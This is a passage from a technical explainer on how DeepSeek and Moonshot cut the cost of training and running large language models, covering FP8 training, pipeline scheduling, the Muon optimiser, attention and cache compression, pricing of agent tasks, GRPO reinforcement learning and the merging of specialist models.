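Developers usually train language models in BF16, a 16-bit number format. FP8 numbers use 8 bits, so they need half the memory and half the time to send, and an H800 can do twice as many operations per second on them. A chip's processing score under the export rules is the same in both formats, so a lab that can train in FP8 may get up to twice as much work from a chip with a given score.

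Using 8-bit numbers can reduce accuracy because 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. Software normally multiplies all the numbers in a matrix by one scaling factor, chosen so that the largest just fits the format. A single extreme value can then make the scaling factor so small that ordinary values round to zero. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scaling factor, so an extreme value affects only the numbers in its own group or block.

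The H800 itself caused a second problem. Multiplying matrices means adding up thousands of products, and in FP8 mode the chip keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2%. It solved this by moving the subtotal to a more precise 32-bit register after every 128 products.

DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in V3's training in FP8 but kept the more sensitive parts, including attention, the router and the output layer, in higher precision. It also kept a high-precision master copy of the weights, because many training updates are too small to change an 8-bit number. DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result. Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier open model of this size that had used FP8 in training.

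### Overlapping communication with calculation

V3 is too big for one chip, so DeepSeek divided its layers into 16 stages on different chips and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines. Almost every layer requires sending tokens to their experts and back. This communication took about as long as the calculation itself, so with a simple schedule the chips would have been idle half the time.

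DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, processes the data in small batches and works on two at a time. While the chips calculate attention for one batch, the network carries the other batch's tokens to their experts. DualPipe also sends batches through the 16 stages from both ends at once, which shortens the idle periods when some stages have nothing to work on yet. For P stages, these periods add up to

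ordinary schedule: (P − 1) × (F + B)

DualPipe: (P/2 − 1) × (F&B + B − 3W)

where F is the time for a batch's forward pass through one stage, B is the time for its backward pass (which works out the corrections), and F&B is the time for a forward and a backward pass running together. W is the part of B that calculates the corrections to the weights. Suppose F and W each take one unit of time, B takes two and F&B takes three. With 16 stages, the ordinary schedule wastes 45 units and DualPipe wastes 14. An earlier schedule called ZB1P would waste 15, so most of DualPipe's advantage comes from hiding the communication.

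This requires each chip to hold two copies of its share of the parameters, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units just to move data. Idle periods still took up about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step.

### The H800's slow links and the four-machine limit

Each of DeepSeek's machines holds eight H800s. By DeepSeek's measurements, a chip can send about 160 GB/s to others in the same machine, but its network connection to other machines carries at most 50 GB/s. The eight experts V3 chooses for a token could be in eight different machines, so the token might need eight trips over the slower network.

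V3 limits each token to four machines. For each machine, the router adds the two highest expert scores. It keeps the four machines with the highest totals and picks the eight highest-scoring experts from those. The token crosses the network once for each machine, and the faster links inside the machine then pass it to all the chosen experts there. This at least halves the worst-case traffic, though a token may miss a high-scoring expert on a fifth machine.

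The four-machine limit is only partly an adaptation to the H800, though Zhao and colleagues present it as one. Nvidia slowed the links inside each machine to comply with the export rules, while the limit reduces traffic on the network between machines, which is just as slow in a typical H100 cluster. The more direct response to the slower links was to avoid tensor parallelism in training. This common method splits a single multiplication among several chips, which must then exchange results in every layer, so it works badly over slow internal links.

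The controls also limited the size of the cluster. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

V4 dropped the four-machine limit, so each token could go to its best experts on any machine. To make this possible, DeepSeek redesigned how it spread the model over chips and wrote a single program for the expert layers that calculates, communicates and reads memory at the same time.

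### The Muon optimiser

After each batch, training produces a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. An optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, while another, Muon, treats each matrix of weights as a whole.

Muon starts with a matrix M, a running average of recent gradients. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal. If one direction has a strength of 100 and another a strength of 1, an ordinary step would consist almost entirely of the first. Muon moves equally far in both, so the model also learns from weaker patterns in the data. Computing U and V exactly would be slow for a large matrix, so Muon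 approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) reported that Muon "substantially outperforms" AdamW at the same model size and compute. The company's earlier experiments had suggested Muon needs only about half as much compute as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned AdamW more carefully and found smaller gains. Muon and similar optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The Chinese labs' models are far larger, so it's unclear how much Muon saves them.

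Muon also made training less stable at first. In Moonshot's larger tests, some scores inside the attention layers grew out of control. Moonshot trained K2 with a modified version, MuonClip, which shrinks the weights responsible when a score gets too high. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. Stability matters for a lab with few chips because a bad jump may force it to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the work. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4, and K3 applies it separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

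### Hyper-connections and Attention Residuals

DeepSeek and Moonshot have both changed the way information passes from layer to layer. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running total:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ)

where xₗ is the vector that enters layer l and Fₗ is what the layer does to it. These residual connections let information skip past layers, but a single vector has to carry everything. What an early layer contributed can get lost under the output of dozens of later ones.

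Hyper-connections, which DeepSeek did not invent, replace the single vector with several parallel ones, stacked in a matrix X:

Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + CₗFₗ(AₗXₗ)

Aₗ combines the parallel vectors into one input for the layer, Cₗ distributes the layer's output among them, and Bₗ mixes them. The layer still works on a vector of the usual length, so the extra calculation is small. But DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers. If mixing enlarged the signal by 5% in each layer, the signal would grow almost 19-fold over 60 layers.

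V4's manifold-constrained hyper-connections prevent this by requiring Bₗ to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1, as in the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Because each row adds up to 1, each new vector is a weighted average of the old ones. Because each column adds up to 1, the sum of the vectors stays the same. Such a matrix can't enlarge the signal overall, and since multiplying two doubly stochastic matrices gives another one, this holds at any depth. To produce Bₗ, the software makes every entry positive, then alternately rescales the columns and rows to add up to 1, repeating this 20 times.

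Moonshot's Attention Residuals let each layer choose what to read from earlier ones. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), slightly simplified, the input to layer l is

aₗ = Σ αₗ,ᵢ vᵢ, with αₗ,ᵢ = exp(qₗ · norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(qₗ · norm(vⱼ))

Here v₀ is the token's initial vector, vᵢ is the output of layer i, and norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Each layer learns its own query qₗ and gives more weight to the earlier outputs that match it. The weights add up to 1 and can differ from token to token because the outputs do. An ordinary model gives every earlier output the same weight.

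The full method must keep every earlier layer's output in memory. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a version that saves memory by adding up the outputs of neighbouring layers and storing only the sums. K3 groups its 93 layers into seven blocks of 12 and one of nine, so a layer can select from at most eight block sums and the initial vector. It can no longer select the output of a single layer in a finished block.

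### How Moonshot measured its 2.5-fold gain

*Kimi K3* (2026) claims an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2. To measure such a gain, a lab uses both the old and new recipes to train models with increasing amounts of compute. For each recipe, it fits a curve to the models' loss on text held back from training, then compares how much compute the two recipes need to reach the same loss. On Moonshot's fitted curves, the K2 recipe needed 2.5 times as many training operations as the K3 recipe to reach the same loss.

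This is a sensible method, but it measures the architecture, the data and the training recipe together, so it gives no separate figure for Attention Residuals or any other single change. Better data could account for much of the saving, especially if the new training text is more like the held-back text. The measure also counts operations rather than chip-hours, so it would overstate the saving from a design that needs fewer operations but leaves chips idle. Loss on held-back text is also only a rough guide to how well the finished model writes code or does research. No outside lab has the data to repeat the comparison.

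### How fully DeepSeek used its chips

DeepSeek's published numbers allow a check on V3. Pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the compute by the time gives

3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ ≈ 343 trillion operations per second

for each chip. An H800 can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the estimate comes to 35% of the peak.

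Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion operations per second per chip, or 38.9% of the chip's peak. The rule-of-thumb estimate is lower because it leaves out part of the attention calculation. With their count of 250 billion operations per token, the estimate rises to 386 trillion. At their training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days on 2,048 chips, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which also fits the reported figure. All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, but the reported chip-hours are credible because anyone can confirm the model's size from its weights and the speed is normal for this hardware.

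The result is less impressive when measured against the chips' peak for 8-bit (FP8) operations. That peak is twice the 16-bit one, and V3 reached only about a fifth of it. Meta reported using 38–43% of the 16-bit peak when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, on H100s with full-speed links and without FP8. DeepSeek's engineering brought its chips to roughly the same useful speed as Meta's, despite slower links and a model design that needs much more communication between chips.

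Meta's model took 30.8 million H100-hours, nearly 12 times as many as V3, for a similar number of tokens. Most of the difference arose because V3 is sparse and needed only about a tenth as many operations.

### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of V3's training | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
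|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries, and it uses the $2 rate in place of what DeepSeek actually spent on its own chips. Much of the press coverage in January 2025 ignored these limits and compared the figure with American companies' entire AI budgets. The cost of another single model is a better comparison. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 roughly matched on many tests, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that measure V3 was several times cheaper, but it came out months later,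 when training had become cheaper for everyone.

The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1 covers even less, only the training that taught V3's finished base model to reason. The figure comes from the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 and represents 147,000 H800-hours, again at $2 each. By DeepSeek's accounting, the two models together cost about $5.9 million.

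Experiments add a good deal to the compute needed. The larger model in DeepSeek's FP8 test was about the size of DeepSeek-V2, with 21 billion active parameters. Training such a model twice on a trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once in BF16, takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, or 8% of V3's pre-training. That was for a single successful test of one technique. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek limits the compute it spends on experiments by trying most ideas on small models first, then combining the successful ones in a single full-size run. DeepSeek has not published a total for its experiments.

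The hardware costs far more than any single run. SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers for DeepSeek's estimated 50,000 chips at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. These are outside estimates, and DeepSeek shared some of the chips with its parent hedge fund. But even if they are several times too high, V3's final run was a small part of the company's spending. Renting 50,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million, and training V3 used 0.6% of the hours they could supply in that time. SemiAnalysis also reported that DeepSeek offered some recruits more than $1.3 million a year, so five such salaries would exceed V3's reported training cost.

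Less information is available about the 2026 models. Kimi's launch post for K3 gave the efficiency gain but no training cost. V4's parameter and token counts allow a cost estimate. If DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on H800s at V3's speed, pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million chip-hours and cost $16 million at $2 an hour. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the same method gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 17 million chip-hours and $33 million. Moonshot reportedly used much faster Blackwell chips, so its actual hours and prices were different.

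These sums are small for companies that raise billions of dollars, and chips are harder for them to get than money. Pre-training V4-Pro on the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would take more than five months, and pre-training K3 on them would take about eleven.

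## How do they cut the cost of running the models?

A lab pays for chip time whenever someone uses its model, and long texts are especially expensive. Much of the extra cost comes from the computation and memory that the attention layers need. DeepSeek has redesigned attention repeatedly since 2024 to reduce both, while Moonshot replaced most of its attention layers with a different mechanism.

### Attention and the KV cache

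An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the keys of all the tokens so far, then takes a weighted average of their values:

output = Σ wⱼ vⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of a key. The closer the match between query and key, the more that token's value counts. Each layer does this in many heads at once.

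Because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, relating one new token to a million earlier ones would take about 5 trillion operations, while applying the model's active weights to that token takes only 74 billion.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software computes them once and keeps them in the KV cache. This saves a great deal of calculation, but the cache grows with every token. DeepSeek's first large model, from 2023, had 95 layers and kept eight keys and eight values per token in each, with 128 two-byte numbers in every vector:

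95 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 389,120 bytes per token

That model accepted only about 4,000 tokens. A single conversation of a million tokens would have needed 389 GB of memory, almost all that five H100s have.

The cache in use has to be in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the chip reads from it for each token it generates. The weights take up space there too. A chip that serves many users at once can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them, but each user needs a separate cache. Smaller caches let the chip serve more users at a time, so it fetches the weights fewer times per user. This is especially useful to Chinese labs because the export controls also restrict HBM.

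### Why agents spend so much on reading

Running a model has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the prompt. Because the whole prompt is known in advance, the chip can work on thousands of tokens at once, and its calculating speed is usually the limit. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. The chip must fetch the active weights and cached data from memory at each step, so memory speed is usually the limit.

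A chatbot answering a short question spends most of its time on decode. An agent, which uses a model to carry out a task with tools such as a terminal or web browser, has to process far more input. The software adds each tool result to the conversation, then sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step.

As an invented example, suppose a coding agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and calls the model 40 times. Each time, the model writes 1,000 tokens and a tool returns 4,000. Because each prompt repeats the earlier text, the last one is 215,000 tokens long and all 40 total 4.7 million, while the model writes only 40,000. Even if the provider keeps the cache between calls, the model must process 176,000 new prompt tokens, more than four times as many as it writes.

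### Latent attention in V2 and sparse attention in V3.2

DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention. V2 has 128 heads, and storing a separate key and value for each would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V2 instead compresses the token's vector into a "latent" vector c of 512 numbers and caches that. Each head i has its own learned matrices for recovering what it needs:

kᵢ = Kᵢ c and vᵢ = Vᵢ c

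The layer also stores 64 numbers that encode the token's position, for a total of 576. Across V2's 60 layers, at two bytes per number, this comes to about 69 kilobytes per token, less than a fifth of the first model's cache.

In DeepSeek's V2 tests, latent attention scored slightly better than ordinary multi-head attention, even though such heavy compression could be expected to lose information. Its main drawback is for agents. SemiAnalysis's *Kimi K3* explains that latent attention saves work in decode but adds calculation in prefill, and that most other leading open models now use different designs.

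Latent attention makes each cache entry smaller, but every token still has to be compared with all the earlier ones. V3.2, from 2025, added sparse attention to reduce those comparisons. A small component called the indexer first gives each earlier token s a rough score for the current token t:

score(t, s) = Σₕ wₜ,ₕ × max(0, qₜ,ₕ · kₛ)

The indexer has its own small queries q and keys k, and the weights w set how much each of its heads h counts. The layer then applies full attention to only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, so it skips more than 98% of a 128,000-token text.

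The indexer still scores every earlier token, but with much less computation than full attention. Sparse attention also doesn't reduce storage, because later tokens may need entries that the current one skipped. If the indexer misses an important token, that layer can't use it. DeepSeek compared an experimental V3.2 with a model trained the same way but without sparse attention, and found similar results overall, with some scores slightly lower and others higher.

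### Compressed attention in V4

V4 stores fewer entries by combining neighbouring tokens. It alternates between two kinds of layer.

Compressed sparse attention keeps one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is an average of eight tokens with learned weights, and it shares four of those tokens with the previous entry. An indexer then picks the best entries, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro. Heavily compressed attention keeps one entry for every 128 tokens, so a million tokens leave about 7,800 entries, few enough for the layer to attend to them all.

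Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed in a sliding window, because nearby words usually matter most.

With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The computation figure is an estimate that counts low-precision operations as fractions of an 8-bit one. V4-Pro needs less of both even though it has about a third more active parameters than V3.2. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation per token and 7% of its cache.

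Averaging several tokens can blur details such as an exact number or name. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports V4-Pro's results on a test that hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. The score stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but fell to 0.59 at a million. Compression may be part of the cause, but long texts are hard for any model, and there is no uncompressed V4 to compare it with.

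### Shared caches and the encoder-decoder split in V4.1-Flash

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's technical report on its September model, describes two further changes, one to prefill and one to the cache.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, split into an encoder and a decoder of 20 each. In an ordinary model, each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so a prompt must pass through the whole network. In V4.1-Flash, the decoder's long-range keys and values come directly from the encoder's final output. Most prompt tokens can therefore stop after the encoder, so the model uses half as many parameters to read a token as to write one. DeepSeek based the idea on an earlier design called YOCO, short for "you only cache once".

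The end of the prompt still has to go through the decoder to fill its sliding windows. Filling them exactly would require running the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens, because each layer's window depends on the one below. DeepSeek runs only the last 128 and accepts an approximate result.

Layers also share caches. Only four of the 40 layers create long-range entries, and the others reuse them. Some layers select from the shared entries themselves, but most also reuse an earlier layer's selection. Each layer keeps its own queries and sliding window, so layers can still use the same entries differently.

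The cache size follows from the design. An entry has 512 four-bit numbers and 32 bytes of scaling factors, or 288 bytes in all. Its indexer key takes another 68 bytes. Three of the four layers keep one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth keeps one for every token:

(3 × ½ + 1) × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

| Model | Cache for a million tokens | Main saving |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first model | 389 GB | Several heads share each key and value |
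| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 GB | One small latent vector per layer |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 GB | Several tokens per entry |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 GB | Several layers per cache, four-bit storage |

The V2 figure assumes two bytes per number. The table leaves out the sliding windows, which take a few megabytes in V4.1-Flash regardless of the text's length. A server with 40 GB of spare memory could hold 44 conversations of a million tokens each with V4.1-Flash, but none with V2's design.

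DeepSeek reports a negligible loss of quality from the approximate windows and a marginal one from four-bit storage. The effect of the whole redesign is harder to judge, because V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice V4-Flash's total parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Those advantages could have hidden some damage from the smaller cache. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, V4.1-Flash's base model scored 45.2, against 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. DeepSeek warns that wrong selections and approximate windows may still cause failures in cases it has not tested.

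### Kimi Delta Attention

Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention in three of every four attention layers. Each head in these layers stores a fixed-size matrix instead of a list of keys and values that grows with each token. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the matrix's size as 128 × 128. A matrix of that size holds as many numbers as an ordinary head of the same width would store for 64 tokens.

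The matrix W works as a memory: multiplying it by a key should return the matching value. For each new token, the layer first fades the old memory, then corrects it:

W′ = Wₜ₋₁ Dₜ

Wₜ = W′ + βₜ (vₜ − W′kₜ) kₜᵀ

output = Wₜ qₜ

Dₜ contains a separate fading rate for each channel, so some information can fade faster than the rest. W′kₜ is the value the memory already returns for the new key, kₜ. The layer writes only the difference between that value and the actual value, vₜ, and βₜ sets the strength of the correction. The work per token is the same at position 1,000,000 as at position 1,000.

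A fixed-size memory can't keep everything from a long text, and associations with similar keys interfere with each other. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) compared this mechanism with several alternatives in models of 350 million parameters. Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest loss, and mixing such layers with ordinary attention generally lowered the loss further. But average loss in small models is weak evidence of how well a model can recall one detail from a million tokens. K3's remaining layers use latent attention over the full text, which gives it a way to look up exact details.

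K3's 23 or so latent-attention layers still have a cache that grows with each token. If each layer stores as much per token as one of V2's, a million tokens would take about 26 GB, far more than in V4.1-Flash.

The fixed-size memory, W, also makes it harder to reuse an old prompt. Software can cut an ordinary cache back to any earlier token, but it can't remove the latest tokens from W, so the provider has to save copies of W along the way. SemiAnalysis notes that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, saves one every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. In practice, storage for these layers also grows with the conversation.

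### Four-bit weights and lookup tables

V4 stores its expert weights, which make up most of the model, in FP4, a four-bit format. K3 also uses four-bit weights. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each small group of weights shares a scaling factor. Including these factors, K3 would take about 1.5 terabytes if all its weights were stored in four bits, compared with 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. The chip also fetches about half as much data in decode.

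Rounding a finished model this coarsely can damage it. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore round the weights during post-training, so the model learns to work with the rounded values. On current hardware, FP4 weights help V4 by using less memory. They don't make its calculations faster, because the chips multiply them at the same peak speed as 8-bit weights.

V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables called Engram, in addition to its 552 billion main parameters. The last two, three or four tokens determine which entries the model needs. The server can therefore identify the entries before the calculation starts and fetch them from ordinary memory in time, which keeps the tables out of scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

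### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. The software keeps the guesses before the first one that fails the check, then adds one token from the main model. The usual checking method leaves the main model's output probabilities unchanged, so bad guesses waste time but don't reduce the quality of the output.

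If each guess has an independent chance p of passing and the draft contains n guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − pⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − p)

This is about 3.7 with five guesses and p = 0.8. The actual speed-up is smaller because drafting takes time and different tokens may need different experts. V3 drafted one extra token, and DeepSeek reported that 85–90% of these guesses passed and that the model wrote 1.8 times as fast.

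V4.1-Flash's draft module, DSpark, predicts five tokens and estimates how likely each is to pass a check. The server uses these estimates to set how many tokens to check. When the server has few users, checking a doubtful token adds little delay, since the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory. On a busy server, the same check takes computing time away from other users.

### Prompt caching and the price of an agent task

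Providers save the KV cache after a request and reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. In the coding-agent example, only the opening text and the new tool results need prefill. DeepSeek keeps the long-range cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours. V4 also stored sliding-window data there, and that data took up nearly half the space. V4.1-Flash keeps it in ordinary memory for a few minutes and recomputes an approximation from the last 128 tokens if it is gone. This change and the smaller long-range cache cut its drive storage to about an eighth of V4-Flash's.

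The saving reaches users through a lower price for cached input. At launch in July 2026, *Kimi K3* cost $0.30 per million cached input tokens, $3 per million new ones and $15 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4-Pro at $0.044, $1.32 and $3.96 at peak hours in early September, and half that at other times. At those prices, the example would cost:

| | Tokens | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, peak |
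|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 4,524,000 | $1.36 | $0.20 |
| New input | 176,000 | $0.53 | $0.23 |
| Output | 40,000 | $0.60 | $0.16 |
| Total | 4,740,000 | $2.49 | $0.59 |
| Total without caching | 4,740,000 | $14.70 | $6.36 |

Caching makes the task about six times cheaper on K3 and eleven times cheaper on V4-Pro. The example assumes the provider finds every reusable token, 96% of the input, in its cache. Moonshot reports a cache hit rate above 90% for coding. At 90%, the K3 bill would be $3.28.

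Cached input accounts for more than half of the $2.49, even at a tenth of the normal input price. When DeepSeek announced lower prices with V4.1-Flash on 10 September, it said that cached input often makes up a large share of agent costs. It has since moved V4-Pro users to the new model and its rates, so the V4-Pro column shows prices just before the change. Prices also depend on each company's margins and strategy, so they are only a rough guide to what the models cost to run.

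Users can also save money by making the model reason less. V4.1-Flash accepts an effort setting from 1 to 100. Raising it from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, but the model wrote roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 gave most of the accuracy and used less than half as many tokens as a setting of 100.

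## How much comes from post-training, and how much from other labs' models?

Post-training accounts for a large part of what the recent models can do. The clearest evidence comes from models built on the same pre-trained weights, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while V3 solved 39.2%. A lab can get such gains by training a model on its own scored attempts or by training it to imitate a stronger model. American companies allege that Chinese labs have extensively imitated closed models such as Claude and GPT, in breach of their terms of service.

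### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Reinforcement learning is cheapest where software can check the result. A maths problem has a known answer, and a program passes its tests or fails them, so the lab needs no human judges. DeepSeek's algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), dates from February 2024 and compares a model's answers with one another:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
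2. A grader gives each answer a score r.
3. The software calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how far it beat the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and gets it right once. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

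| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 406 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Labs therefore put a lot of work into finding problems that the model solves only some of the time.

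Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a right answer's useless detours gain along with its useful steps. Over many samples the useful steps turn up more often in right answers and come out ahead. To keep any single update from going too far, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

for each token, where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer earns no more credit once its probability has risen by 20%.

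PPO, the usual method before GRPO, trains a second network, often as large as the model, to predict an answer's score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers, which saves the chips and memory the second network would need.

DeepSeek has since varied the method. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes subtracting the mean without dividing by the spread, which would leave the advantages above at +0.75 and −0.25. It also describes using the groups to teach the model to reason at different lengths. Each answer loses some reward for every reasoning token, but less per token when the requested effort is higher, and is compared only with answers written at the same effort level.

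### R1-Zero and R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek used R1-Zero to test whether reinforcement learning alone could teach a model to reason. DeepSeek started with V3's base model, gave it no worked solutions, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for following the required format. During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

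R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of this behavior, although the base model had probably seen many in web text. The answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English.

R1 fixed those problems with a longer sequence of training:

1. DeepSeek trained the base model on several thousand readable worked solutions.
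2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks, and trained the base model on all of them.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about level with the 79.2% scored by OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model. The training improved reasoning much more than knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1%, against 24.9% for V3. The training took about 5.5% as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training.

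Pre-training still limits what this method can do. If the base model never solves a problem, no answer scores higher than the others in its group, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. R1-Zero could start learning because V3's base model already answered about one in six AIME problems correctly.

### Training specialists and merging them

By 2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot had switched to training separate specialist models from the same base and then combining them, rather than putting one model through every kind of training at once.

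For V4, DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. It trained each one first on worked examples and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Where software could not check the result, as with an essay, DeepSeek wrote criteria and had the model itself grade answers against them. It also used reinforcement learning to train the model's grading, so it needed few human judgments.

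To merge the specialists, DeepSeek used on-policy distillation. Ordinary distillation trains a student model on text that a teacher wrote. In the on-policy version, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each point. The student therefore gets corrections on the mistakes it actually makes. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the quantity that training minimises as

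L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ × KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is the i-th specialist and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At each position it equals

KL(π_θ ‖ π_E) = Σ_y π_θ(y) × log(π_θ(y) / π_E(y))

with the sum running over every token y that could come next. This is the "reverse" form because the average uses the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. It mainly penalises the student for favouring tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. If the student gives two possible tokens 60% and 40%, and the maths specialist gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is

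0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

It falls to zero when the two agree.

DeepSeek merged more than ten specialist models into V4 this way. DeepSeek found that the method largely avoided the loss of quality that often comes from averaging the models' weights or running reinforcement learning on all the domains together.

Moonshot trained nine teachers for K3, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. To get the lower levels, it set a token limit for each problem, scored the model −1 for exceeding it, and gradually lowered the limit. In the merging stage, Moonshot gave K3 a reward for each token it wrote, based on the ratio between K3's probability for that token and the matching teacher's, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. This takes less compute than comparing probabilities for the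 whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek rejected a similar shortcut because it made the training signal noisy and often unstable. Moonshot capped the ratio, which should limit the noise.

This kind of distillation is different from the kind in the American allegations. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot built all nine teachers in-house. DeepSeek's method needs a teacher's probabilities for every possible token, but closed services return text and at most the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens, so a lab could not use Claude or GPT as a teacher this way.

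### Synthetic tasks and sandboxes

Maths problems with known answers are easy to find. Training agents takes a more elaborate setup, such as a software project with a bug, a computer to work on and a reliable way to check whether the work is done. Moonshot was already generating agent tasks on a large scale for Kimi K2 in 2025, as *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* describes.

DeepSeek treats each task for V4.1-Flash as a problem, an environment and a system for checking the result. It trains the model to write such tasks, with rewards for making them difficult and free of errors. For coding, the process has several stages:

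1. An agent checks whether a project can run in an isolated environment, picks a starting point in its history and designs a change to make. It specifies tests that fail before the change and should pass after it, and others that should pass throughout.
2. Another agent sets up the environment and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
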